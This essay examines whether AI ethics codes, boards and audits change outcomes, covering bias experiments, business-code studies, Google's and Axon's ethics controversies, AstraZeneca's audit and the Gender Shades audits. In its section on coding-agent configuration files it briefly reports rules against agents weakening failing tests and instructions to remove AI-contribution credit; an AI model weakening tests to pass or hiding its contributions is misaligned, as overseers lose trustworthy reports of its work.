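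The engineers in the control group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of the population. Banks have the same problem, because they know only whether the people they lent to repaid, so a bank that lent mostly to men has few records of women. A second group received representative data. Two more groups received the unrepresentative data along with written help. One got only a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the other got the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Within every group, the researchers also randomly varied the rewards for good performance.

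| What the engineers received | What happened |
|---|---|
| Representative data | Bias fell. About a third of the benefit arose because engineers worked harder and responded more to rewards |
| A reminder about bias | Predictions became more accurate, but mainly because the errors were less scattered, not because they were less biased |
| The reminder and a technical paper | Engineers who understood the advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the resulting algorithms were worse than with the reminder alone |
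| Stronger rewards | These had most effect on engineers who also had the better data |

The reminder mostly reduced random errors rather than systematic ones. A loan model's errors are random if it overrates some applicants and underrates others with little pattern, and systematic if it consistently underrates women. A bank that relied on reminders might therefore make fewer mistakes overall while women still suffered more than their share of them.

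The technical paper was the closest thing in the experiment to a detailed guideline, but engineers who received it did worse as a group than those who received only the reminder. This counts against the view that guidelines only need more detail. The better results among engineers who understood the paper don't show that understanding the advice makes it work, because those engineers were not a random selection and may have been better programmers to begin with. A company could still get some use from such advice by training engineers in it and checking that they had applied it, but the experiment tested neither step.

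Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased data caused most of the bias. A guideline can call for representative data, but an engineer may be unable to obtain it unless someone with a budget pays for it. Changing who writes the code may not be enough either, since the researchers found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased algorithms. However, they found that two men tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

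This experiment provides evidence of a changed system, which the ACM experiment did not seek. It could not show whether harm was reduced, because nobody gained or lost a job through the predictions. The bootcamp engineers were also fairly inexperienced, and the researchers warn that the results may be specific to their setting.

Written arguments can have a large effect on the decisions of people with more authority than an engineer. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments about fairness in AI. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon AI for manual review, even when the AI would have lowered gender and racial disparities. Arguments that compared AI with the existing process had the opposite effect.

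### The longer record of business codes

Companies had codes of conduct long before they had AI principles, and a textbook on them appeared in 1924. Stephanie Kelley, a management analytics researcher quoted in Smith School of Business' *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, regards AI principles as part of the same tradition. If she is right, research on codes of conduct should give some idea of what to expect from AI principles.

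*The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35 per cent found that codes were effective, 16 per cent found a weak positive relationship, 33 per cent found no significant relationship, and 14 per cent had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive. Both critics and defenders of guidelines could support their position by citing these studies selectively.

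The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Some researchers counted a statement of values as a code, while others meant a set of specific rules. Some asked whether codes reduced fraud, and others whether they improved a company's reputation. Most studies recorded only whether a company had a code, not what it said, although codes vary greatly in quality. According to the Institute of Business Ethics' *Quality matters*, 189 companies in Britain's FTSE 350 share index had a public code in 2023, and only 108 of those codes met the institute's standard for a good one.

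Methods matter at least as much. In 61 per cent of the studies, researchers asked people for their impressions, and people tend to think well of their own company's code. In a 1980 survey, 91 per cent of managers were satisfied with theirs. Only four studies used more or less objective records. One compared 485 American manufacturers and found that codes had a slight but not significant effect on how often regulators took civil action. Even this result is hard to interpret, because a company that expects legal trouble has an extra reason to adopt a code.

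Measuring a code's effect too soon can understate or overstate it. Kaptein and Schwartz observe that studies of students give less favourable results for codes than studies of managers and employees, perhaps because many test students immediately after a single reading, which they call a simplistic approach to how codes influence attitudes. The same criticism applies to the ACM experiment, although its professionals did no better than its students. A company's early enthusiasm for a code may also fade. At Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands, damage to company vehicles fell by 25 per cent within six months of a new code being introduced. This is a real change in outcomes, but a figure from one airport after six months cannot show that the code caused the fall or that it lasted.

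The studies tell us more about what a code needs to be accompanied by. In an exercise with students, a code made a difference only if it came with sanctions. The Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, found in 1994 that a code without other support was associated with worse employee perceptions of ethical behaviour at work, while a code backed by training and an ethics office was associated with better ones. Pressure from a manager can also outweigh a code's protections. In a 1982 experiment, participants imagined that their boss wanted them to sign a report with a false profit figure and destroy the real numbers. Some were told that the company's code gave amnesty to employees who told the boss's superior the truth, yet their decisions differed by only 3 per cent from those of people whose code did not cover the situation. The researchers concluded that codes are not very effective.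 Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the result shows only that the boss had more influence than the code. That is a fair point, but an engineer whose boss wants to launch a biased loan model could face the same problem.

In *Toward Effective Codes*, Kaptein (2011) later tested several of these conditions together: the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers supported it in practice. A model that included all of them accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in observed unethical behaviour, while the code's existence alone accounted for very little. This is a correlation, and companies that communicate well and have supportive managers probably differ in other ways too, so the result does not show that a company could cut misconduct by a third by improving its code.

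A code may also lack some of the effects a company most needs. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, a survey of 613 American management accountants, found that those in organisations with corporate codes perceived less wrongdoing but were no more willing to report the wrongdoing they did see. A bank that wants its staff to speak up about a biased model may therefore need a reporting channel and protection for those who use it.

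Later research has not resolved the disagreement. *Effective, but not all the time*, an experimental study of how a code's design affects its results, still describes the evidence as mixed. According to the paper, most of the relevant studies in a 2019 review by Babri and colleagues are favourable to codes, but the meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart and colleagues links having a code with less ethical conduct. The two findings are compatible if codes help in well-run companies but companies with problems are especially likely to adopt them.

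AI developers often seem to lack the support that makes codes work. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51, and concluded that ethical guidelines rarely reach daily engineering work. This is a small convenience sample, but the finding agrees with Vakkuri and colleagues' earlier interviews in Finland with people on three health-care AI projects. Those developers could imagine how their systems might hurt someone, but they had no method for dealing with that risk. Only one project pursued transparency about its data and algorithms, which was a formal requirement there.

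### Ethical instructions for coding agents

Developers now also write guidance for coding agents, which are AI systems that write, test and change programs. They steer these agents with configuration files, most of which contain instructions in ordinary prose. In October 2026, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects on GitHub in *Ethics by Configuration*. They used two language models to find statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples of the results by hand. They found such statements in 39.4 per cent of the files and 61.5 per cent of the projects.

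Many of these instructions are concrete. One file forbids the agent to remove tests or make them easier when its work fails them, and another limits each operator's agents to ten proposed changes a day so that human reviewers can keep up. Of the 95 files that the researchers read closely for accountability, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, but only 15 called for a person to review its output. Developers have evidently turned some broad principles into practical instructions, which Munn thought might be impossible.

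They have done so mostly for their own working environment. Of the excerpts that the researchers read closely, 57 per cent named developers, project maintainers or members of the project's community, and 20 per cent named the software's users or society. Fairness usually meant translating text or making software accessible to people with disabilities. These are worthwhile aims, but none of the 93 fairness files in the sample dealt with discrimination or bias. Some projects instructed the agent to work against transparency. Six of the 15 files about crediting AI for its contributions contained an instruction to remove the credit. The narrow focus is partly natural because the files are about how to work on a project, and the instructions may benefit people they do not name.

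The 39.4 per cent figure is a generous measure of adoption, because Gao and colleagues counted any instruction whose content matched a principle. A rule against leaking passwords counts as ethics even if its author thought of it as ordinary good engineering. The study did not test whether agents obey the instructions. An agent can disregard a sentence in a file, as a developer can disregard the ACM's code, but a permission setting can block a forbidden command outright. Settings and other structured or executable files made up only 1.4 per cent of the files with ethical content, though the true share may be higher because the search could miss rules written as code.

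The effect of a written code should be easier to test on agents than on people. A researcher can give an agent the same task many times, with and without an instruction, and count how often it weakens a test or exposes a password. Gao and colleagues recommend building such benchmarks. But a good result would show only that agents follow the instructions they receive, and a bank's agent may have received none about treating women fairly.

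## Principles and ethics boards inside Google, Axon and AstraZeneca

The developers in the ACM experiment read a code once, and nobody was responsible for enforcing it. Companies can do more. Google published AI principles and appointed staff to apply them. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, paid outside experts for advice, and the drug company AstraZeneca underwent an audit of how it governed its AI. None of these was a controlled trial, so nobody can be sure what the companies would have done otherwise, but they show how guidance fares over months or years, when following it can mean losing business.

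### Google's pledge not to build weapons

Google's AI principles came out of a staff protest. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and Palantir took over the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google also published its principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

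Google had already told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it published its principles, so they cannot be credited with that decision. They also allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. But they did affect some later decisions. In October 2018 Google stopped competing for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it may not have given up much by withdrawing.

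Google's refusal of a lending project is better evidence that a review under very broad principles can change a company's conduct and not only its wording. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division had considered using AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. After weeks of internal discussion, the division turned down the paid work because the system might perpetuate racial and gender bias. The bank's loan model carries the same risk.

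It is harder to show that these refusals reduced harm. The financial firm could have built the system itself or gone to a less cautious supplier. Maven continued after Google left, and Tom's Hardware puts its present size at $13 billion. A refusal may still delay a project or leave the customer with a worse product, but a company that declines a contract rarely learns what happened next.

### The advisory council and the ethics researchers

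In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on applying its AI principles. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one appointee, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigration. Another appointee withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

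Munn's complaint that Google's council could not veto a project is fair, but the council collapsed before that could matter. Google had chosen all the members, and many of its employees did not accept the choice. Consulting employees first might have avoided the dispute, or it might only have started it earlier, since people who disagree about transgender rights will also disagree about who should advise on fairness.

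Google's internal critics also fared badly. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI research team. In late 2020 managers asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, or to remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

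The two sides disagree about why the leaders left, and a company may dismiss someone for mishandling its files. Still, the team lost both its leaders within three months of a dispute over research that criticised a technology important to Google's business. Google had appointed people to find such problems but kept the power to decide whether they could publish their findings. An employee at the bank who suspected the loan model was unfair might reasonably conclude from such a case that it was safer to say nothing.

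### Why Google dropped the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) confirmed the change from screenshots of the earlier page. In the new text, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). This commitment is harder to check than the one it replaced. An inspector could have found out, at least in clear cases, whether Google was building a weapon, but could dispute indefinitely whether human oversight was "appropriate".

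The old pledge also left some cases unclear. In 2021, while it was in force, Google won a share of Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Nimbus provides Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools. Google has said the contract is not aimed at military work relevant to weapons. These statements could both be true, because a general-purpose tool is not itself a weapon even if a weapons manufacturer uses it, and a pledge about what a company builds does not settle what its customers may do with the product.

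Google explained the change in a blog post by two senior executives. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*, quotes their remark that "the technology has evolved rapidly" since 2018. This is a reason to review a rule about weapons, but not obviously a reason to drop it, since more capable AI is also more useful in weapons. The executives' more serious argument was that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments which share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Someone who accepts this could regard the old pledge as a mistake and its removal as an ethical decision.

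Critics pointed to the timing. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the revision came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show which motive was decisive. The goal of keeping AI out of weapons clearly conflicted with that of helping democratic governments defend themselves, and Google settled the conflict alone. Because the company had made the promise voluntarily, nobody outside it could insist on being consulted before it withdrew the promise.

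### Google's military work in 2026

Google continued to review military projects internally after it dropped the pledge. In February 2026 the company pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It cited a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says internal records showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. If the review was the real reason, people inside Google could still stop a weapons project a year after the company dropped its written ban. But by giving a different reason in public, Google avoided setting a precedent that employees could cite later.

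Two months later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. *Google's Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations* reports that the signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Legal experts consulted for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) concluded that the restrictions do not legally bind the Pentagon.

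The terms seem weaker than those of OpenAI, a direct competitor. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock, one of Nolan's experts, cautions that OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses may undermine that assurance.

The protest of 2026 resembled that of 2018, but this time Google did not give way. It told its staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining position, and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists through which staff could organise. Google's competitors had also accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused them, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain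 risk. Anthropic has fought the label in court with mixed results. In 2018, refusing mainly lost Google one contract, but by 2026 a refusal could also threaten its other government business.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, Turner recounts that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that nobody evaluated Turner's proposed framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts. Turner also rejects the argument from democracy, holding that a company can work with Western democracies without agreeing to everything a particular administration demands. This seems right, because the case for selling AI to a democratic army does not require the seller to give up its say over how the AI is used.

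Turner reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, insisted after the deal that Google's AI principles had not changed. If he meant the 2025 text, he may well be correct, and this illustrates Munn's charge that such principles are meaningless. The same principles were compatible with leaving the drone competition in February and with signing the classified deal in April, so a reader could not have used them to predict either decision.

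Staff continued to leave. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned over the military contracts. In a letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human". Resignations like hers show that some employees took the old commitments seriously, but so far they have not changed the contract. The pledge lasted nearly seven years and ended before the Pentagon asked for Google's most capable models.

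### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon gave its outside advisers a better start than Google gave its council. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of experts in AI, privacy, policing and civil liberties. Axon chose the first members, but existing members suggested and ratified later ones. Each member received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) records that the company answered every request for information. Members signed confidentiality agreements about unreleased products but could criticise Axon publicly. An ombudsperson from the board also heard employees' concerns.

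Axon's ethics board had no power to approve or block a product. Most of the civil rights and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, partly because of the confidentiality agreements. Some of them published an open letter expressing concern about the board's composition and working principles. The board's members acknowledged that they were less diverse than they should be, but thought they could do more good by taking part.

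The board's first major advice concerned face recognition. A body camera that could match faces against a police database might identify a wanted person, but it might also lead an officer to stop someone innocent. The board concluded in 2019 that the technology was not reliable enough to justify this use ethically. It found that face recognition was less accurate for women than for men, and for people of colour than for white people. The board said that error rates would at least have to fall a great deal and become equal across groups. It also wanted evidence of real benefits, and open democratic debate in any place that proposed to adopt the technology. It preferred to discuss false positives and false negatives separately instead of "accuracy", because the two kinds of mistake harm different people. In a search for a missing child, for example, a false negative could rule out the right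 child.

Axon agreed the same day to keep the technology off its cameras, as Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) announced. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff. Axon made this decision before several larger technology companies stopped selling face recognition to the police. This was a clear success for an advisory board, with two qualifications. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were then working on putting face matching into a product, so it was not giving up something it was about to sell. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* also quotes its chief executive, Rick Smith, as promising only that Axon would not sell such products "at this time".

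### The Taser drone

Three years later the board opposed a project that Smith wanted, Axon's proposed pilot programme for a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. The board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot in May 2022. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. About a week after the shooting, Axon announced that it would develop the weapon anyway, for use in schools and other places where mass shootings might occur. The board had never evaluated that use, according to the Policing Project's summary of a later report by the members who resigned.

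Nine of the board's 12 members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to the drones and to the plan to surround possible targets with cameras that would stream live video. They wrote that they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they had seen that happen.

Smith argued that a drone that could disable a gunman within seconds might save children's lives, and compared the device to a fire sprinkler. He also complained that the members had resigned before Axon could address their technical questions. But the board had stressed in 2019 that it needed to see products at the earliest possible stage, when changing them was still cheap. By announcing a new use for the drone without consulting the board, Axon bypassed the arrangement that had made the board's advice useful. Smith described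 the announcement as the start of a public dialogue. The board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, replied that it amounted to "jumping over the head of the board".

After the resignations, Axon halted the project, at least for a while, which the board's vote had not achieved (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). The public had also reacted with hostility to the announcement, so the resignations may not have been the only reason. Resigning also used up the board's main source of influence, because advisers can do it only once. Axon remained interested in drones and later bought a manufacturer of military drones, according to the full headline of The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

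### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. About 50 officers wore them. The software compared recorded faces with a list of 6,341 people the police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and another of 724 people wanted for serious crimes. The trial had some safeguards. Officers did not learn of matches while on patrol, and trained reviewers examined the results afterwards. The cameras searched for faces only in daylight and only when an officer had switched them to active recording, which officers were supposed to do during a call or an investigation.

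Axon can argue that it kept its word, since its 2019 promise was temporary and the technology has improved. Smith calls the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch. But Axon acknowledges in the Associated Press story *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* (Daily Herald) that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board's minimum condition was equal performance across groups. Friedman said that a pilot was a good idea in itself, but wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and objected that the police had gone ahead without a debate among elected politicians. Motorola, Axon's main competitor, told the Associated Press that it could add the same feature but had held back on ethical grounds. It did not rule out adding it later.

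Public oversight was also confused. The province's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy risk assessment on the day they announced the trial, and said they had started without her approval. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need her approval. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, the civilian commission that oversees the police had reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which the commission's chair disputed.

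During the trial, a "critical fault" stopped the system from matching faces for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks to make up for it. By spring 2026 the police had not published their report, which the commission expected before any further step. So there was no public record of how many matches the cameras made, how many were wrong, or whether the errors fell more heavily on Black and Indigenous residents. Without those figures, no one can test Axon's claim of better accuracy or the critics' fear of biased errors on the Edmonton cameras.

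Axon followed the board's advice on face recognition for about six years, though for the last three, most of the people who had given it were no longer on the board. During that time, nobody was wrongly stopped because an Axon camera had misidentified them, which probably reduced harm. But the advice bound Axon only as long as Axon agreed with it, and the board's conditions for reconsidering were never part of any contract or law.

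### Why ethics staff lose arguments

Gebru and the members of Axon's board were well known enough to attract press coverage when they left. Most people who work on AI ethics in companies have less influence and publicity. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 of them, including employees, academics and consultants, and observed industry workshops and training programmes. Their findings, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), help to explain how a company can employ ethics staff and still change little.

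The basic difficulty is that ethics staff lack authority. Senior leaders seldom backed them firmly, so they had to persuade engineers and product managers one at a time. A product manager who declined to listen usually faced no consequence, while an ethics worker who persisted took a personal risk. Companies also reward staff for results they can count, such as products launched on time. If the bank's ethics officer asks for a month to test the loan model on women's applications, everybody can see the delay, but nobody has a figure for the wrongful refusals the test might prevent. Even a product manager who sincerely cares about fairness may therefore launch the model.

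Frequent reorganisations make this worse. Someone who depends on persuasion needs to know which manager will listen and what the company has tried before. After a reshuffle, that person loses those contacts and has to start again. A formal power to delay a launch would survive a reshuffle much better than a friendship with the head of product. Google reorganised its responsible AI work under a new head in February 2021, around the time Mitchell lost her job.

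These interviews have an obvious bias. People who work in AI ethics have reason to blame management for their disappointments, and their managers might have complained of vague advice that arrived too late. But the account fits the earlier finding that developers felt pressure to put performance first, and it explains why adding more ethics staff may not help if they have no more power than existing staff. Ali and colleagues think regulation could help by giving leaders a reason to prioritize ethics and protecting people who raise concerns.

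Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the people whom ethics staff are trying to persuade. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"), they spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation, and interviewed some of its staff. The organisation's governance team had already produced templates, step-by-step instructions and training, but most of the data scientists ignored them. One filled in a design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation, because only the section on data sources helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its assessments after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied.

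One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. But compulsion ensures only that forms are completed, as the team that filled in its forms afterwards shows. A form can affect the product only if somebody reads it before the launch and can send it back.

Nahar and colleagues tried instead to make the harms harder to dismiss. They used a language model to write short, surprising stories about how a participant's own system might hurt someone. In one, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses a particular lift and puts off fixing it, although a disabled employee depends on it. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read ordinary stories, and they found five times as many new categories of harm. This fits the ACM experiment's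 hint that a vivid, relevant scandal may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But the test measured only how people thought about harms, and practitioners who identify a harm still need time and a manager's consent to change the software.

### What AstraZeneca's audit examined

An outsider can investigate these obstacles by auditing the company as well as its software. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) calls an audit ethics-based if its criteria are ethical principles. The audit can cover a person, a department or a technical system. For the loan model, a functionality audit would review the reasons behind its decisions, a code audit would inspect the program, and an impact audit would examine its effects on applicants. Mökander and colleagues recommend combining these approaches, since most serious failures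 come from flawed requirements, such as having the model predict the wrong thing, rather than from coding errors.

Such an audit differs from a code of conduct because the organisation has to demonstrate that it meets the standard. But the standard can be any coherent and justifiable set of principles, including the organisation's own, and Mökander and colleagues accept that auditing is not morally good in itself. In 2024, an auditor applying Google's principles could have asked whether a military project broke the pledge on weapons, but a year later the principles no longer contained that pledge. If a company can rewrite the criteria whenever they become inconvenient, even an honest and competent auditor will eventually approve whatever it does.

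AstraZeneca published principles for its use of data and AI in 2020, and its audit against them is one of the few that researchers have observed from the inside. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi spent 12 months observing the company as it prepared for and underwent the audit. They found that the main difficulties were ones that any large organisation has when it tries to govern itself, although earlier research had led them to expect that much would depend on technical matters, such as how to measure a model's fairness.

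AstraZeneca had to apply the same standards across a decentralised company, where separate parts of the business develop or buy their own systems. It also had to decide what the audit should cover, which was difficult because "AI" can mean anything from a model that proposes new drugs to a routine statistical tool. Too narrow a definition can leave harmful systems unaudited, while too wide a definition can take up the auditors' time with spreadsheets. The company then had to explain the new procedures to its staff and persuade them to change how they worked, which the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed had failed to do.

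These are ordinary problems, which is mildly encouraging. Companies have long imposed common rules on distant offices for accounting and drug safety, and they don't have to settle what fairness means before they begin. However, AstraZeneca volunteered for the audit, works in an industry where regulators already expect careful records, and funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. A company with worse habits would probably have cooperated less, and might never have let the researchers in.

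Measuring outcomes remained difficult. A governance audit can establish that a company has assigned responsibilities, classified its systems by risk and trained its staff. These steps make it more likely that somebody will notice a problem, but auditing them does not measure whether patients fared any better.

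## The Gender Shades audits of face analysis

An audit can also test a company's products instead of its procedures. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then a graduate student and not yet at Google, tested three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as male or female. They didn't need the companies' cooperation, because software developers could already submit photographs to the programs.

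Buolamwini had come across the problem by accident. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, she had built an art installation that followed viewers' head movements. It worked so badly for darker-skinned people that her team needed a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate it.

### The first audit

The usual test photographs could easily hide such a fault. In two existing collections, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well while failing many of the others. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where many members were women. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a scale of six types that doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The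 researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker, and split each group by gender.

| Share misclassified, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ (from the Chinese company Megvii) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
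| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Photographs of darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the total but 61 to 72 per cent of the errors, depending on the company. A customer who saw only the last column might have thought Microsoft's program was good enough for anyone.

The African parliaments' photographs tended to be of lower quality, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes about men or lighter-skinned women in these portraits, but it misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women, so photo quality was not the main cause. Skin colour may not have been the whole cause either, because the training data may also have lacked these women's facial shapes or ways of presenting themselves.

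### Named and unnamed companies

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three companies' latest programs in August 2018. They also tested programs from Amazon and the much smaller Kairos, neither of which the first audit had named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
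|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's program went from roughly 56 mistakes about them to 4. Amazon had as much money and engineering talent as the companies named in the audit, yet its error rate was close to IBM's and Face++'s before the audit. This suggests that publicity made a difference, and that the whole industry was not simply improving at the same pace.

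This comparison is rough, however. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved since then, from a worse starting point. The comparison group was only two companies, and Raji and Buolamwini did not pick them at random. They included Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to the first audit. If the publicity from that audit also prompted Kairos to improve, the comparison would understate the audit's effect.

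IBM gave a different explanation for its improvement. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of its Watson AI system, told the MIT Media Lab that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months, and not specifically in response to the paper. The timing partly supports him, because IBM released the model only 66 days after the researchers sent it their results. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months, which left more time for the audit to affect their work. But Gebru had joined Microsoft's research arm by the time the results became public, so Microsoft may have had prompting from inside the company as well as bad press.

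The companies might also have tuned their programs to these particular portraits. The researchers had not shared the collection, but their paper explained how to rebuild it, and IBM tested its new model on a replica. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) provides a check on this because it used photographs of 80 celebrities instead. In October 2019, Microsoft's accuracy at guessing gender differed by only 0.25 percentage points between the best and worst of the four groups. The difference was 0.5 points for Amazon, which the second audit had named nine months earlier, and 19.1 points for Clarifai, which neither audit had named.

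Amazon's apparent improvement after being named strengthens the case that public audits work. But Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon Web Services, told FedScoop, a technology news site, that the second audit had tested an outdated version and that Amazon had since improved the software. If so, some of the improvement may have come before Amazon was named, but after the first audit had made the problem notorious. Most likely, the audits hastened repairs, some of which the companies would eventually have made anyway.

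### Why the companies responded

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as answering to a forum that can ask for information, discuss it and impose a sanction. Buolamwini and Gebru had no legal power to do any of this. They got the information by using the programs as a customer would. Press coverage, such as the February 2018 *New York Times* headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", provided something like a sanction.

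Gender Shades adapted its procedure from computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately before they publish it. The companies received the paper, with their names removed, in December 2017 and had several weeks to respond. Publicly naming the three competitors together then put pressure on each, because customers could see which had done worst and which fixed its product first.

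The result was also easy to understand, because the program's answer either matched the label or didn't. A bank can argue about which measure of fairness its loan model should meet, but Microsoft could hardly defend a program that was wrong about a fifth of darker-skinned women. The error rate was still open to some dispute. IBM reported 3.5 per cent for these women where Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent, because IBM counted only answers to which its program assigned more than 99 per cent confidence.

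Finally, engineers knew roughly what to do. Microsoft said it had broadened its training and test data, collected more images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. This agrees with Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, in which representative data reduced bias and a reminder mostly did not. But collecting more diverse data can compromise privacy. To make its product fairer, IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures had consented to that use.

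An outsider would find it much harder to audit the bank in this way. Researchers can't easily submit a thousand realistic loan applications, and they don't know which of the refused applicants would have repaid. Public audits may also give companies an incentive to fix only the audited tasks, as Raji and colleagues suggest. In the celebrity test, Microsoft's and Amazon's programs still guessed age about 29 percentage points less accurately for darker-skinned women than for the group they judged best.

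### Why accuracy did not settle police use

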